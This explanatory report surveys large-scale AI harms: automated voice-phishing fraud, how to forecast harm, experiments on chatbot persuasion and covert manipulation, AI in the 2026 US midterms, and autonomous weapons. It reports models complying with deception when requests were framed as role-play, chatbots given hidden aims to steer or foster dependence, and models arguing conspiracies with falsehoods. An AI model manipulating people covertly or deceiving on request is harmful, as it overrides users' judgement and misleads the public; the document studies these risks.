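# Large-scale societal harms from advanced AI and why they are hard to forecast

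## From an AI capability to harm across a society

A societal-scale harm is damage to a large share of a population or to an institution it depends on, such as its elections, banks or power grid. Concern that artificial intelligence could cause such harm centres on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, from writing text and code to producing speech and operating a computer. "Advanced AI" means the most capable of these systems and whatever companies, governments and criminals build on them. The harms that researchers worry about include the manipulation of beliefs, autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), mass surveillance, cyberattacks, and the combined effect of many ordinary uses that look harmless individually. Researchers disagree about how large these harms will be and how soon they will come, partly because they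 are very hard to forecast.

AI is already widely used. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed evidence up to December 2025, counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. Its capabilities have grown even faster. The same report found that AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of 50%. This is a looser standard than reliable completion, but by the same METR measure the figure was only about one hour in March 2025.

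### The effect chain

Several things have to happen between the appearance of a new capability and damage to a society. This effect chain has five steps:

1. Capability: an AI system can do something that could cause harm.
2. Access: people who would misuse it, or deploy it carelessly, can obtain it and afford it.
3. Use: they do so, and often enough to matter.
4. Effect on people: the use changes what people believe, own, suffer or are able to do.
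5. Society's response: police, companies, legislators and the public react, and their reaction makes the final harm smaller or larger.

Good evidence for one step may be very weak evidence for the next. Telephone fraud is an example. A fraudster used to need a human caller for every call, which kept voice phishing (fraud by phone call) small compared with fraud by email. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could replace the human caller. The system turned the other person's speech into text, passed it to a language model playing an invented character, and turned the model's reply into speech, repeating this until one side hung up. It phoned 240 volunteers, who were playing employees of a fictitious company, and 52 percent of them gave away sensitive information.

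Later work supports the same conclusion. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, presented 4,100 American adults with recordings or transcripts of AI-generated scam calls. A post about the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives the main result in its title. It adds that frequent users of AI were no better at recognising an AI voice than people who had never used it, and that a caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance whether or not the listener thought the caller was a machine. The capability therefore looks real, but no one in either experiment faced an actual thief, and Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to ordinary life.

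Access is easier to establish. The 2024 team built its caller from phone numbers, speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice, all services that anyone can buy. The language model refused direct requests to deceive people but complied when the researchers framed them as role-play. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how wary the victims were.

Criminals use these tools somewhat differently from the experiments. In September 2026, Greek police described one gang's method, reported in vimatisko.gr's *Κλωνοποιούσαν με ΑΙ τις φωνές συγγενών και άδειαζαν τα θύματά τους* (2026). A caller would ring a victim with a story, typically about installing a fibre-optic line. If the victim had doubts, the caller suggested checking with a relative and asked for the relative's number. The gang then phoned the relative, posing as a mobile phone company, to record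 a sample of the voice. They rang the victim back and used an AI copy of that voice to confirm the caller's instructions. People made these calls and used AI only to imitate the relative. Police have tied the gang to at least six frauds and arrested two men as they collected jewellery worth €30,000. The sums can be far larger when the target is a company. In November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), US prosecutors accused three people of defrauding companies of nearly $130 million by using AI to impersonate executives.

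The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints connected to AI, with $893 million in losses. Complaints of all kinds numbered about a million, with $20.9 billion in losses. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, accounted for a little over $5 million.

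These figures are almost certainly too low, because many victims never complain and others complain without knowing that AI played a part. The FBI's total covers only complaints that refer to AI, as PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for the same year, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that it applied one multiplier throughout. Such a multiplier allows for victims who never complain, but not for those who didn't know AI was involved.

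The harm depends as much on how people respond as on the fraud itself. In the 2024 experiment, 77 percent of participants who had heard nothing about the risk gave away sensitive information, compared with 33 percent of those given the strongest warning. Criminals also adapt to people's precautions. Calling a relative to check is sensible advice, but the Greek gang built its method around people who follow it. One harm can also weaken the response to later ones. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein proposes judging each risk partly by whether it would disrupt the institutions people need to deal with the next one.

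On current figures, AI phone fraud is a serious crime problem but not a societal-scale harm. It would become one if automated calling spread the losses across a large share of the population, or if people stopped trusting the telephone, which banks, hospitals and emergency services rely on. The experiments suggest that automated calling could technically spread losses that widely, but they cannot show whether it will.

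### Three categories of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm, as the phone fraudsters do. Malfunctions are failures of the AI system itself, from invented facts and faulty code to a loss of control, in which nobody can any longer direct or stop the system. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across a society and its economy, and can arise even if each system does what its owner wants. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

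Cyberattacks and deliberate manipulation count as malicious use. The category's boundary is unclear, since Bengio and colleagues also describe companion apps that developers have tuned to hold attention and that foster unintended dependence. A breakdown that spreads from a faulty AI system through shared infrastructure is a malfunction. Harms that build up across many deployments and that no single actor causes are systemic.

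Autonomous weapons and state surveillance are harder to classify, and the 2026 review has no separate section on either. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens in order to silence them is using it maliciously, and a weapon that attacks the wrong people has malfunctioned. But two rival armies could hand more and more decisions to machines because each fears reacting too slowly, even if nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts this case in a category called the AI race, in which competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems. It includes autonomous weapons in that category and puts surveillance under malicious use. Its other two categories are organisational risks (accidents inside the bodies that build or run AI) and rogue AIs (systems that escape human control).

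Other possible large harms include biological attacks and job losses. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will remove. The evidence up to December 2025 showed no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Sohl-Dickstein warns against treating such harms as competing scenarios, because he expects variants of many of them to arrive at the same time.

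### What a forecast of harm must state

"AI fraud will soon be costing Americans a fortune" is a vague prediction. A precise version is "There is a 60 percent chance that the FBI's internet crime report for 2027 will show more than $2 billion in losses from AI-related complaints." The numbers are only illustrative, but the precise version has five parts that the vague one lacks or leaves unclear.

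The event is a loss that someone reports to the FBI in a complaint connected with AI. Without that definition, one reader might think of distress scams that use cloned voices and another of fake investments, which cost victims more than a hundred times as much in 2025. The threshold, $2 billion, replaces "a fortune". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used a much higher threshold when it asked experts about 24 risks. It defined a catastrophe as on the order of 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and that dollar figure is more than a hundred times the FBI's total for all AI-related losses. The date, the end of 2027, replaces "soon", which could never be proved wrong. A bank or a legislator can use the probability to judge how seriously to take the warning, since 5 percent and 60 percent call for different preparations.

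The fifth part is the resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether the event has occurred. The result can depend on which data source the rule uses. If someone had predicted early in 2025 that AI-enabled fraud would cost Americans more than $1 billion that year, the prediction would have been wrong by the FBI's count of $893 million but right by the Consumer Federation's estimate of $6.3 billion. Even a clear criterion can become a poor measure of the harm. Reported losses might double simply because victims learn to recognise AI, even if there is no more fraud than before.

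Where would a number like 60 percent come from? A common starting point is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The FBI's count of AI-related losses began with 2025 and so offers no history, but its count of all internet crime losses does:

| Year | Reported losses, all internet crime |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion |
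| 2023 | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion |

AI-related losses would have to grow about 2.2-fold in two years to pass $2 billion in 2027. Total losses grew that fast in one of the four two-year spans in the table, from 2020 to 2022, which gives a base rate of 25 percent. A forecaster might choose a probability well above that because the tools are improving and victims are learning to identify them. How far above is a matter of judgement, and four overlapping spans are weak evidence for any starting point.

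The forecaster can put part of that judgement into conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. The Greek gang still used human callers, so suppose the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that criminals will switch to fully automated calling by the middle of 2027. The forecaster puts the chance of passing $2 billion at 80 percent if they switch and 55 percent if they don't. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.60. Breaking the number up shows which link in the effect chain it depends on. It also lets two people who disagree find out whether they disagree about the switch to automation or about its consequences.

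A single outcome cannot show whether 60 percent was a good estimate, because events with that probability should fail to happen four times in ten. The test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 60 of every 100 events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 60 percent will happen. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts with known outcomes, which forecasters can eventually build for yearly fraud totals but not for disasters that have never happened.

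Governments often have to decide well before then. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act on a risk before the evidence is available, their measures may fail or do harm, but if they wait, the damage may already have happened. In 2024, a legislator worried about AI phone fraud could consult an experiment with 240 role-playing participants. The FBI published its first annual count in April 2026, and even three years of counts will not be available until 2028. But a law based on the 2024 experiment might well have targeted fully automated calls and so missed the gang in Greece.

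## Manipulation of beliefs and behaviour

To harm a whole society by manipulation, someone would have to change what very many people believe or do, usually while others are telling them the opposite, whereas a phone fraudster only has to deceive one person for a few minutes. Experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change a person's mind in a single conversation. How much AI influences people in everyday life is far less certain, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, suggests the effect is much smaller.

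### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation means influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by process. Rational persuasion works only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

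Manipulation can be hard to identify in practice because accurate statements can still mislead. A pharmacist might recommend a drug by citing accurate trial results without disclosing a commission from the manufacturer. Chatbots can mislead in a similar way. In one experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. It still raised belief in them somewhat by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, which checking each claim separately would mostly miss.

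Researchers also disagree about hidden influence that benefits the person. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, whatever the outcome, because it overrides a person's judgement. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats whether influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong as separate questions, so a chatbot that secretly steers a user toward healthier habits may be manipulative and still defensible. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That test is better suited to fraud than to a campaign that slightly shifts a million people's opinions.

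Most studies record only whether a participant's belief changed, so they cannot show whether the participant was tricked or heard a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

### How AI could influence a population

The most familiar form of manipulation is a deliberate campaign, in which a government, party or company uses AI to produce messages or instructs a chatbot to favour one side. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This was easy to notice. Velez and colleagues studied whether users would notice if a company gave its chatbot a subtler instruction.

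Campaigners could also have AI agents pose as people on social media. They would give each agent an invented identity, an account and a goal, then leave it to post, reply and make friends. The automated phone caller described earlier already played an invented character. Human operators can run only a limited number of such accounts, but software could run thousands, answer every reply individually and make a fringe opinion look popular. This concern is still mostly inferred from what AI can do. The best-documented foreign operation of the 2026 US midterms spread fake videos and did not depend on conversation.

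Third, chatbots may repeat other people's falsehoods. Many search the web before answering, so a false story planted online can reach users as an apparently neutral answer. The risk is highest in what researchers call a data void, when a claim is circulating but no reliable reporting on it exists yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* points out that search engines have had this problem for years.

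AI can also influence people without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Costello and colleagues found a hint of this when they had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative, better at arguing and less adversarial than the model that argued against it. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the misleading model.

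User approval can also discourage open persuasion. Velez and colleagues used a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, to score two sets of replies to the same messages. Replies that made a political point indirectly scored well above replies that argued for it openly. Training for approval might produce chatbots that flatter and hint more than they argue openly. Neither study tested this by training a model on approval.

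### What experiments have found

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 participants discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. Participants' views moved by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive. At that rate, doubling a 12-point effect through computing power alone would take between six and seven tenfold increases. The amount of information in a model's arguments mattered more, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Extra training aimed at persuasion also helped, so a campaigner would not necessarily need the largest model.

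Costello and colleagues tested whether true claims have an advantage in persuasion in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, was almost exactly as persuasive as the modified version in both directions.

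The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. In the last experiment, they tested four leading models of the time. An AI fact-checker with web access rated the models' claims. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue *for* the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
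| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect with about half the rate of falsehoods of Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, so stating more falsehoods did not make a model more convincing. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three developers had not, and an operator who wants to mislead people will choose a model that complies.

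Other results from the same experiments are more reassuring. When a second conversation corrected the false claims in the first experiment, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Participants were also much less willing to repeat the conspiracy theory than to believe it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of participants who would publicly post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. However, the posts were mock-ups, and the correction came immediately, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

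The findings above concern only how well persuasion works. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both this and a model's tendency to manipulate, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group turned over information cards that also favoured one side. In some conversations the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in others they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive. Afterwards they asked participants to commit to an action and back it with money, which is a stricter test than an opinion rating.

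When prompted to manipulate people, the model did so, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. Results differed between topics and between countries, so a test on American voters may be a poor guide to how the model would affect Indian patients. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so counting such tactics in a model's output may be an unreliable way to test for danger.

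Shen and colleagues found the same problem with everyday advice. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or promoting a paid product. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some systematically overestimated it and others underestimated it.

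### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that people might not willingly sustain long political discussions with AI outside a survey. Effects measured in an experiment can differ greatly from those in ordinary life, and Velez and colleagues tried to measure this difference.

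They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, including web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it through tasks such as planning trips. On 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- The covert group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once in a session.
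- The control group used the chatbot without those instructions.
- The open group also used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, its members had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The choice of basic income as the subject favoured the persuader, because few Americans hold firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or AI. The researchers also paid every participant to have at least ten conversations a week.

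| Shift toward the chatbot's side | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales. By that measure, one open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect is also barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The one-point change in support could easily be due to chance.

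The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and the share reached 60 percent by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

Low exposure accounts for only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing a persuasive argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on the people reached is about 0.068, twice the group average. Among people who had an opening for such a conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimate was 0.14, about double again, which suggests that some of the influence wears off quickly. The open conversation was still about two and a half times as effective,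 probably because it was a sustained argument, while the covert chatbot made passing remarks. The median number of words in sentences about basic income was 54 in the covert chats and 212 in the open chat. The 24-hour estimate is only indicative, because participants' own behaviour determined who had a late opening. Widening the window to seven days lowers it from 0.14 to 0.087.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot told to present it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at a similar rate, it would still be several times larger than that of the covert campaign.

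More exposure did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations gave it the most openings to persuade them received more than twice as many persuasive arguments as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys also showed no increase in the effect over time. Members of the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But the two groups sent about the same number of messages and trusted the chatbot about equally.

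This result is good evidence that survey experiments overstate what a chatbot can achieve by dropping occasional hints about one policy. The effect would probably be even smaller on abortion or immigration, where views are firmer and conversations rarer. Ordinary users are also not paid to chat, so the result may not generalise to them.

Other forms of covert influence could work better. The researchers kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, and they did not train the model to be persuasive. They also did not test slanting answers across many subjects at once or drawing on biased sources, both of which a company could do. The results provide little evidence about people who ask a chatbot directly how to vote, because those people raise the subject themselves and invite a full answer. Such requests seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company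 behind Claude, which found that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

A one-point shift could still decide a close election if it were real and reached enough people. But if a tenth of voters used the manipulated chatbot, a one-point shift in support among them would change the overall result by only a tenth of a point.

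### What limits campaigns, and what could remove the limits

AI can produce persuasive text at almost no cost, but campaigners still have to get people to read it, whether by buying advertising, building an audience or getting material past a social network's moderators. Many people avoid politics when they can. Those who do pay attention also hear from the other side, which has the same tools.

Political scientists had found that campaign messages have small effects before chatbots were in wide use. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported in 2020 that political advertisements had small effects across 59 randomised experiments, whatever the message or the audience. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments found that contact from campaigns hardly persuaded anyone in general elections. Velez and colleagues describe the covert effect they measured as comparable to that of a campaign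 advertisement. This evidence suggests that AI makes a weak form of persuasion cheaper, which matters most to campaigners who previously couldn't afford it.

Future systems may have larger effects because they may not face the same bottlenecks. AI companions, which people use for friendship or emotional support, are the clearest example. Users already talk to them about fears, family and money, so manipulation would not depend on someone mentioning economic policy. One scenario that Shen and colleagues designed begins with a user who says they have no one to talk to. A model with a hidden aim of increasing dependence could present itself as the only place that person can turn to.

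A chatbot has to change someone's mind before it can change what they do, but an AI agent that picks its user's news, drafts their letters or does their shopping could directly affect what they read, send and buy, possibly without the user ever hearing an argument. Biasing a million such choices would require control over the agent or the sources it relies on.

It is less clear that a long relationship makes people easier to persuade. In the basic-income experiment, participants who already trusted the chatbot moved somewhat more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Results from twelve weeks with a general-purpose assistant are also a poor guide to the effects of several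 years with an AI companion. The prediction that manipulation will soon be a major harm assumes that such relationships will make a large difference, which no comparable field experiment has yet tested.

### The November 2026 US midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first American national elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 political ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI by early September. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the higher final total and reports that 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, mainly because spending in 2024 was close to zero. Most of the money presumably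 paid for airtime that campaigns would have bought anyway for conventional ads.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so viewers often had no way of knowing that AI had been used. An ad by the Republicans' Senate campaign committee against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, did include the words "AI-generated". It showed a computer-generated Talarico reading out social media posts that the real one had written years before (The Express Tribune, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*). The ad again illustrates how hard it is to draw a line between authentic and fabricated material, since the words were Talarico's own but the performance was invented.

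A second Talarico video was an outright fabrication. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, and showed a supposed former student accusing him of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated it (MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026). A video against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, used the name and picture of a former intern, who said the claims attributed to her were entirely made up. Farid called that one a "fairly low-tech fake". A week after the Talarico video appeared, copies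 of the videos were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

AI also helped to spread the story. The morning after the video's release, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview in search results and Microsoft's Copilot about the accusation, and all three repeated it. NewsGuard also found that AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards the month before. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots or simply benefited from them.

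AI may have made the 2026 operation cheaper or more convincing, but the same network had already succeeded without it. In 2024 the network circulated a video making a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. According to the AI Incident Database, the video reportedly reached millions of people, and its makers used an impersonator and no AI.

Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees also blamed Russia for an online campaign to discredit candidates. The official response may have been weaker than in earlier years. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes declining cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners.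 The US cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified some Russian videos in past elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the new ones.

Only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that people asked mostly for facts, such as the date of the election, and much less often for advice on whom to support. In tests by the Princeton researcher Kevin Greene, chatbots that answered questions about when, where and how to vote were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often when he asked in Spanish. That error rate is troubling because a wrong answer about a polling place could keep someone from voting, even if no one was trying to manipulate them.

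These figures count money, views, shares and wrong answers, not the votes AI changed. People were not randomly assigned to see the Talarico video, so its viewers may have already differed from other voters, and the secret ballot hides how they voted. The overall result is also weak evidence of AI's effect. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress, even though most AI-made ads came from the Republican side and the Russian videos attacked Democrats. But Democrats might have won by more without those ads and videos.

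Not all of the 850,000 first-day viewers were Texas voters, but if they had been, and one in a hundred had switched sides because of the video, that would be 8,500 votes in a state where Senate races draw millions. That many votes would matter only in a very close race. This rough estimate leaves out everyone who saw the accusation later or heard it from a chatbot. It also leaves out any damage to trust in elections, which election officials regard as their most valuable asset. A better estimate would require a platform to withhold some political material from a random sample of users and compare how they and other users voted, or at least whether they voted.

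## Autonomous weapons

An explosive drone can clearly kill the person it hits, so the effect on people is the most certain part of the case for concern about autonomous weapons, whereas it is the least certain part of the case for mass manipulation. Governments and researchers disagree about whether wars would kill many more people if machines decided whom to attack, and about how much armies already let machines decide.

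### Human control over an attack

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have had weapons that meet this definition for decades, such as ship-mounted guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

An attack has four steps. Sensors first detect an object. A person or a program then classifies it, for instance as a tank or a tractor. Next comes the selection of that object as a target, and finally the attack itself. Weapons differ in which of these steps they leave to a person:

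| System | Who selects the target | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely controlled drone | A pilot watching live video | Just before impact |
| Software that recommends targets | An officer, from the software's suggestions | At approval, or later if the weapon used can be called off |
| Drone that flies its own final approach | A pilot, who marks the target on a screen | When the pilot marks it, or later if the radio link holds |
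| Supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | During the seconds in which a supervisor can override it |
| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Before launch |

Only the last two rows describe autonomous weapons. The systems in the other rows can use a lot of AI, but a person still chooses what to attack.

That person may have very little time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its final 500 metres in 18 seconds. If one supervisor oversees 20 drones and all of them need approval within the same minute, the supervisor has three seconds for each decision. A ship that detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, has 83 seconds for all four steps. Navies accept automatic fire in that situation because a slow decision could sink the ship, and because very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed. Classifying targets is much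 harder for a drone searching a town for enemy soldiers.

### Why jamming pushes makers toward autonomy

Many small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jammers disrupt this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres before the target, where the jammer is closest and a hill or building may also block the low-flying drone's signal.

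Some makers have replaced the radio with a thin optical fibre that unspools behind the drone. Jamming cannot affect it, and the pilot stays in control. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

Other makers let software take over when the link fails. The pilot marks a target, and the drone tracks it by camera until impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army would need about a fifth as many drones for each hit.

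The pilot still selects the target, so these drones are not yet autonomous weapons. But a drone that can follow a tank already carries most of the hardware it would need to look for one. Jamming also stops the pilot from calling off an attack, so designers have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact should land, turn back or carry on. An army losing most of its drones to jammers has a strong reason to let them carry on.

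### What armies have used so far

In Ukraine, the best-documented form of autonomy is the final approach that Bondar describes. There is much less evidence that weapons have chosen their own targets. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances in conflict zones but not widely. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) mentions alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but does not identify a weapon or an attack. Such claims are difficult to confirm because a drone that picked its own target may differ from one steered by a pilot in only one software setting, and the two leave similar wreckage.

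The reports from Gaza concern software that recommends targets. The Israeli military has described using a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. The more serious allegations concern a second system, Lavender, which reportedly used surveillance data to rate how likely individuals were to be militants. *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (Abraham, 2024) cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, and that the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

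Even if the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved and carried out the strikes. But a 20-second check may catch few of the software's mistakes. A rule that requires human approval but sets no minimum for the time or information the human must have would permit what the officers described.

The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and has said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*, an analyst from Bondar's think tank discusses the use of AI to strike Iranian missile launchers. The assurance about human decisions is the military's own, and outsiders cannot check how much time or information the decision-makers had.

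### Attacks without a pilot for each drone

An army with 1,000 drone pilots who each fly ten attacks a day can carry out 10,000 attacks a day. If the drones find their own targets, the limit becomes the number of drones the army can build and launch. Autonomous weapons could also remove a political limit, because a ruler who wants to massacre civilians currently needs many people to take part, and some may refuse.

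Sceptics reply that pilots are not the scarcest resource, because attackers also need explosives, batteries, vehicles and launch crews within range of the target. Defenders can use nets, guns and interceptor drones, and automate their own defences. Artillery and bombing have destroyed whole cities without any autonomy.

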